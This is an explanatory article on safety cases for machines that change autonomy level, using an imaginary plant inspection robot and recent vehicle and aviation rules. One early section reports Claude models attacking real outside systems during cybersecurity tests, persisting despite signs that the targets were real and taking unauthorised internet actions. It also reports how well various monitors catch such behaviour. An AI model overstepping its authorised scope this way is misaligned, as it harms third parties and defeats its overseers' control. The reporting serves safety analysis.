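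Rules learned from users' decisions have the same weakness as a robot whose operator approves everything. *AutoSpec* revises its safety rules using actions that people have marked safe or unsafe, including those they approved or rejected. If people approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the revised rules will allow those commands.

### When the test environment was real

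In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of released versions. That much freedom is reasonable only if the test network is isolated, so the operating envelope depended on isolation. The models kept the same freedom when that condition failed.

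In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic saw the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet they had reached was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

The three models that it studied closely responded differently to the evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was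 part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation alone is not enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

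The incidents also show which monitors can detect that an agent has left its envelope. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour and that auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Hitomi's fault detection failed similarly when it relied on the same wrong estimate as the satellite's controls. A test network needs a check that is independent of the model, such as an alarm for any connection to an outside address.

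## How the safety of a changing system is argued

No single kind of evidence covers a machine that changes its level of autonomy, so before the inspection robot starts work, somebody has to combine the evidence and judge whether it is enough, usually by writing a safety case.

A safety case consists of a *claim* about the system, *evidence* such as a proof or a test result, an *argument* for why the evidence supports the claim, and the *assumptions* the argument relies on. Suppose the claim is that the robot, driving at 1 m/s, never hits a stationary obstacle. The evidence is brake tests and a proof that the guard's program triggers at the right distance. The argument is that the robot needs one metre to stop and the guard brakes before the gap is that small. The assumption is that the floor is dry. If the floor is wet, the claim is false even though all the evidence is still correct.

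*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports what six British regulatory and safety bodies expect of such a case for an inspection robot. They expect the case to cover every mode of operation, including fallback modes, and to state its assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. In one example, the designers of a robot that photographs a room containing radioactive material assumed that radiation would stay stable once the robot was inside. For the imaginary inspection robot, that assumption would have failed at 07:50, when its radiation count rose.

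### A case for the inspection robot

The main claim might be that the robot's risk of injuring someone in this plant is acceptably low, whichever levels of autonomy it uses and however it changes between them. Five other claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence that fits | Gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each level is safe inside its envelope | Proofs about the robot's rules, brake tests, operating records for that level | Dangers that nobody listed |
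| Every transition is safe | Model checking of all twelve transitions, staged handovers with distracted operators | Surprises that testers did not think to stage |
| The robot is at the right level for its surroundings | A proof of the rule for changing level, measured rates of missed exits and false alarms | Conditions the robot cannot sense, such as a slippery floor |
| The robot can reach a safe state from any state it can enter | Calculated safe sets, brake tests on ramps and wet floors | Places where a stationary robot is itself a danger, such as a fire exit |
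| Somebody or something checks the assumptions during operation | Independent instruments, inspection logs, a named person who must respond | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

Together, these five claims cover every moment of the shift. The robot is always either changing level or staying at one, inside or outside that level's envelope. When it is outside, the claim about the right level limits how long it stays there, and the claim about safe states limits what can happen until then. Checks on the assumptions keep the other four claims up to date. Any of the claims could still be false, but an engineer who finds a new danger knows which one it threatens.

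A machine with one fixed level would not need a claim about transitions, and "every transition is safe" is too vague to test. It has to be broken down. For the drop from level 4 to level 2 at 07:25, the engineers might claim that:

- the robot stops before it gives up level 4
- the braking guard keeps running throughout
- the robot does not move again until the operator approves
- people nearby can tell that the robot is waiting and may move again.

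A model checker can establish the first three for a model of the software, but somebody has to watch how scaffolders behave around a waiting robot to establish the last.

### How small risks and doubts add up

Suppose the plant will accept ten dangerous failures per million hours and allows two of them to come from changes of autonomy level. The robot changes level three times in a two-hour shift, or 1.5 million times in a million hours, so at most one change in 750,000 may be dangerous. Three thousand staged trials without a failure support only the claim that at most one change in 1,000 is dangerous, which would allow 1,500 dangerous changes in a million hours.

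The argument can close this gap without more trials of the transitions. A faulty transition injures someone only if the braking guard fails too. If the guard fails in fewer than one in 1,000 faulty transitions, the expected number of dangerous failures falls to 1.5 per million hours, which is within the allowance. But a guard that works 999 times in 1,000 in normal operation may do much worse during a faulty transition, because the fault that disrupted the transition may also have disabled the guard, as it could in Benjumea and colleagues' robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the regulators at the workshop wanted tests to show that a robot's AI and its safety system are independent. Testers could deliberately cause faulty transitions and count how often the guard fails.

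Doubts about separate claims also add up. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the five claims can count on only 75% confidence that all five are true, because the five 5% doubts might not overlap. A safety case can therefore be weak as a whole even when every part looks convincing.

### Guidance for autonomous machines

Engineers can follow *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), by Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues (2022) at the University of York. It divides the work into eight stages, each of which produces part of the safety case. Engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, and then work through requirements, design, failures and verification. One stage deals only with what happens when the system leaves its defined context, which helps with the claims about the right autonomy level and about safe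 states. No stage is devoted to changes of autonomy level, so engineers have to look for transition hazards themselves when they analyse scenarios and failures.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a long list of topics that a safety case must address. It sets no minimum performance levels, but it requires an independent assessment and measurements during operation that would reveal a false claim. It is intended for machines that work without human supervision, so it fits the robot's level 4 much better than the other three levels.

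Car makers already rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it, and how well someone could control the outcome. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that the control rating should include how dependably the vehicle can transfer to a fallback and how well observers can predict what it will do. Manufacturers would check predictability partly through studies with observers. This is one of the few proposals that would require engineers to measure predictability for each hazard, but it is not part of the standard.

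### Updating the argument during operation

Fisher and colleagues point out that certification usually assumes a fixed set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. Their self-certifying machine therefore carries two models. A *safety model*, extracted from the safety case, lists the assumptions and limits that keep the machine acceptably safe. A *self model* describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the machine can diagnose a fault and rely on another sensor, change its mission or alert the operator.

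A *dynamic assurance case* extends this idea to the argument itself. Leahy and colleagues describe it as a record of requirements and their links to other information that may change after deployment. Suppose the inspection robot brakes on a recoated floor and measures a deceleration of 0.5 m/s² where its safety case assumes 1 m/s². The software marks the assumption as false and follows its links to the claims that depend on it. It finds that the guard's 3.25-metre gap for an approaching person is now too short for driving at 1 m/s, which would need 5.25 metres. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs only 2.75 metres, so it can make the claim hold again by halving its speed, without changing its autonomy level.

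The software can follow only the links that engineers have recorded and test only the assumptions it can measure. There should also be limits on how it may repair the argument. Fisher and colleagues expect a machine to detect that it is leaving its certified limits and keep the problem from getting worse, but not to recertify itself. As with autonomy levels, the software could withdraw permissions, but only people could restore them. Each automatic withdrawal is still a transition, so the safety case has to cover it.

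A manufacturer can look across a fleet for warning signs before anyone is hurt. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows UN vehicle rules, reports a test of two such signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Neither measure concerns changes of autonomy level, but the plant could count how often the robot brakes hard within ten seconds of a change, which would give it some warning of a bad transition before an accident.

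### Looking for reasons to say yes

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already believes. A team asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Leveson wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

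The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they saw the search for hazards as paperwork.

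An engineer could make the same mistake with the inspection robot. If asked to show that the drop to level 2 is safe, the engineer will correctly note that the robot stands still. If asked instead to show that the drop is dangerous, the engineer might think of a scaffolder who assumes the waiting robot is broken and steps in front of it.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept much of this criticism but keep the safety case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they propose that engineers record every serious doubt about a claim as a *defeater* and then deal with it. The engineers may refute it with evidence, change the design or the claim, or accept the remaining risk openly. For the claim that people can tell when the robot is waiting, the defeaters might include:

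- A worker wearing ear protection does not hear the tone. The engineers add a flashing light.
- A visitor does not know what the light means. The plant allows visitors into the galleries only with an escort.
- Steam hides the light. The engineers have no answer yet, so the robot may not use level 4 where steam is likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want engineers to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose the robot successfully hands over control 20 times to an operator who expects it. If the handover fails only when the operator is distracted, the robot would still pass this test, so the result hardly supports the claim. Now suppose the operator is distracted in every trial, and a faulty handover would fail one time in ten. A faulty handover would then pass all 20 trials with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so a clean result is about eight times as likely from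 a sound handover as from a faulty one.

By the same test, Benjumea and colleagues' proof about their stop rule is not evidence that the robot stops, because the proof would hold even if the robot's brakes were broken.

Recording doubts about a safety argument, called defeaters, helps only if the doubts are serious. A team that wants its robot approved can fill a page with objections it knows how to answer. The plant would do better to pay outsiders to find defeaters, and to publish the unanswered ones alongside the conclusion. Leveson's complaint that advocates of safety cases have little scientific evidence for their benefits also applies to recording defeaters. Nobody has shown that machines with recorded defeaters have fewer accidents, but a regulator can at least see which doubts the team considered.

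### What the new UN rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two forms. Each country decides how much of Global Technical Regulation 26 to write into its own law. Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to Regulation No. 185, and it fails only if more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

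These rules centre on a safety case, in which manufacturers must argue that the system is free from unreasonable risk and support the argument with simulations, track tests and road tests. They must also keep monitoring the cars after sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, notes that the draft contains no numerical performance targets. The draft does contain broad requirements, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

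Manufacturers must justify handovers within the single safety case. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, lists the safety of interactions between user and system as a separate part of the draft. The European Commission has also proposed guidance on the evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Under this guidance, manufacturers would explain which scenarios they chose for testing the fallback and why that number was enough. They would test with people who resemble real users, not only with engineers.

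The change from automated to assisted driving remains unsettled. The car keeps steering, but the driver becomes responsible for it. A driver who sees the wheel still turning by itself could easily miss the difference, a textbook case of mode confusion. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new rules do not cover assisted systems. Separate UN rules do, and under those rules, published on EUR-Lex, the system never replaces the driver. Germany and the UK proposed in December 2025 to let an automated system fall back to assisted driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In May 2026 the working group listed this kind of transition among the matters that still need amendment or improvement.

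According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for handovers in October 2026. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not driving safely. If too little time remained for a handover, the car would bring itself to a safe stop instead. Unlike the older UN rules for motorway lane-keeping, the proposal would protect a startled driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds. It would also create a new transition, in which the car overrules a person who has just taken over, and manufacturers would need evidence that the car does this only when it should.

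### Britain's roads and Europe's aircraft

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the draft includes principles on hazards, weather, predictable behaviour around other road users and operation within defined limits. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft but wants clearer definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

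No area in ITS UK's summary covers changes of level, although "operating within defined limits" comes close. The Act deals with handovers separately, allowing a car to demand that the person in the driving seat take over if that person has enough time and the car can cope safely when nobody responds. A manufacturer in Britain therefore has to justify how the car hands over to a driver, but the law does not require a separate argument for every other change of level.

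The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and Level 3 systems decide and act largely on their own. The paper gives guidance for Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA released a first set of formal specifications on trustworthy AI for comment.

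Under EASA's scheme, makers of a system that can operate at several levels must classify it at the highest. Under such a scheme, the inspection robot's makers would need level 4 evidence for the whole machine. EASA also divides Level 2 into two grades. A system falls into the higher grade, which has more demanding requirements, if person and machine can change their division of tasks while they work. This approach is cautious about the levels themselves, but it does not require a separate argument for each transition.

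### When stopping is the failure

For a life-critical function, the safety argument normally includes a limit on the risk of injury that no benefit to the mission can justify exceeding. British regulators also expect designers to reduce the risk below this limit until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Stopping is therefore an easy choice for the inspection robot on an ordinary shift, because losing an hour to a false alarm is only a minor inconvenience to the plant.

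For a mission-critical function, a needless stop may make the whole mission fail. Suppose a space probe has to fire its engine for ten minutes to enter orbit around a planet, and halfway through, a monitor reports overheating. If the engine stops, the probe flies past the planet. If half of such alarms are true and true overheating destroys the probe 40% of the time, continuing loses the mission in 20% of cases, while stopping loses it in nearly all. The designers should therefore make continuing the default and focus on a backup that can finish the burn.

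That calculation changes if the probe can try again. In December 2010 the Japanese probe Akatsuki shut down its engine early while trying to enter orbit around Venus, and the attempt failed. The probe survived, so engineers were able to use its small thrusters to put it into orbit five years later. A safety case for a mission should therefore count what stopping preserves as well as what it loses. If stopping in the example left a 30% chance of a successful second attempt, it would lose the mission in 70% of cases, still far more than continuing does.

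One machine may need both kinds of argument. Suppose coolant is escaping in the pump hall, everyone has left, and the inspection robot is on its way to close the valve when its radio link fails. On an ordinary shift it would stop and wait, but if it stops now, someone in a protective suit has to go in. If it continues at level 4 with an 80% chance of closing the valve, someone has to go in only one time in five. Continuing is both the mission-critical choice and the one that exposes fewer people to danger, and the safety case should contain a separate envelope for it. That envelope depends on the hall being empty, which the plant should establish by counting people at the assembly point, because the robot's camera might miss someone.
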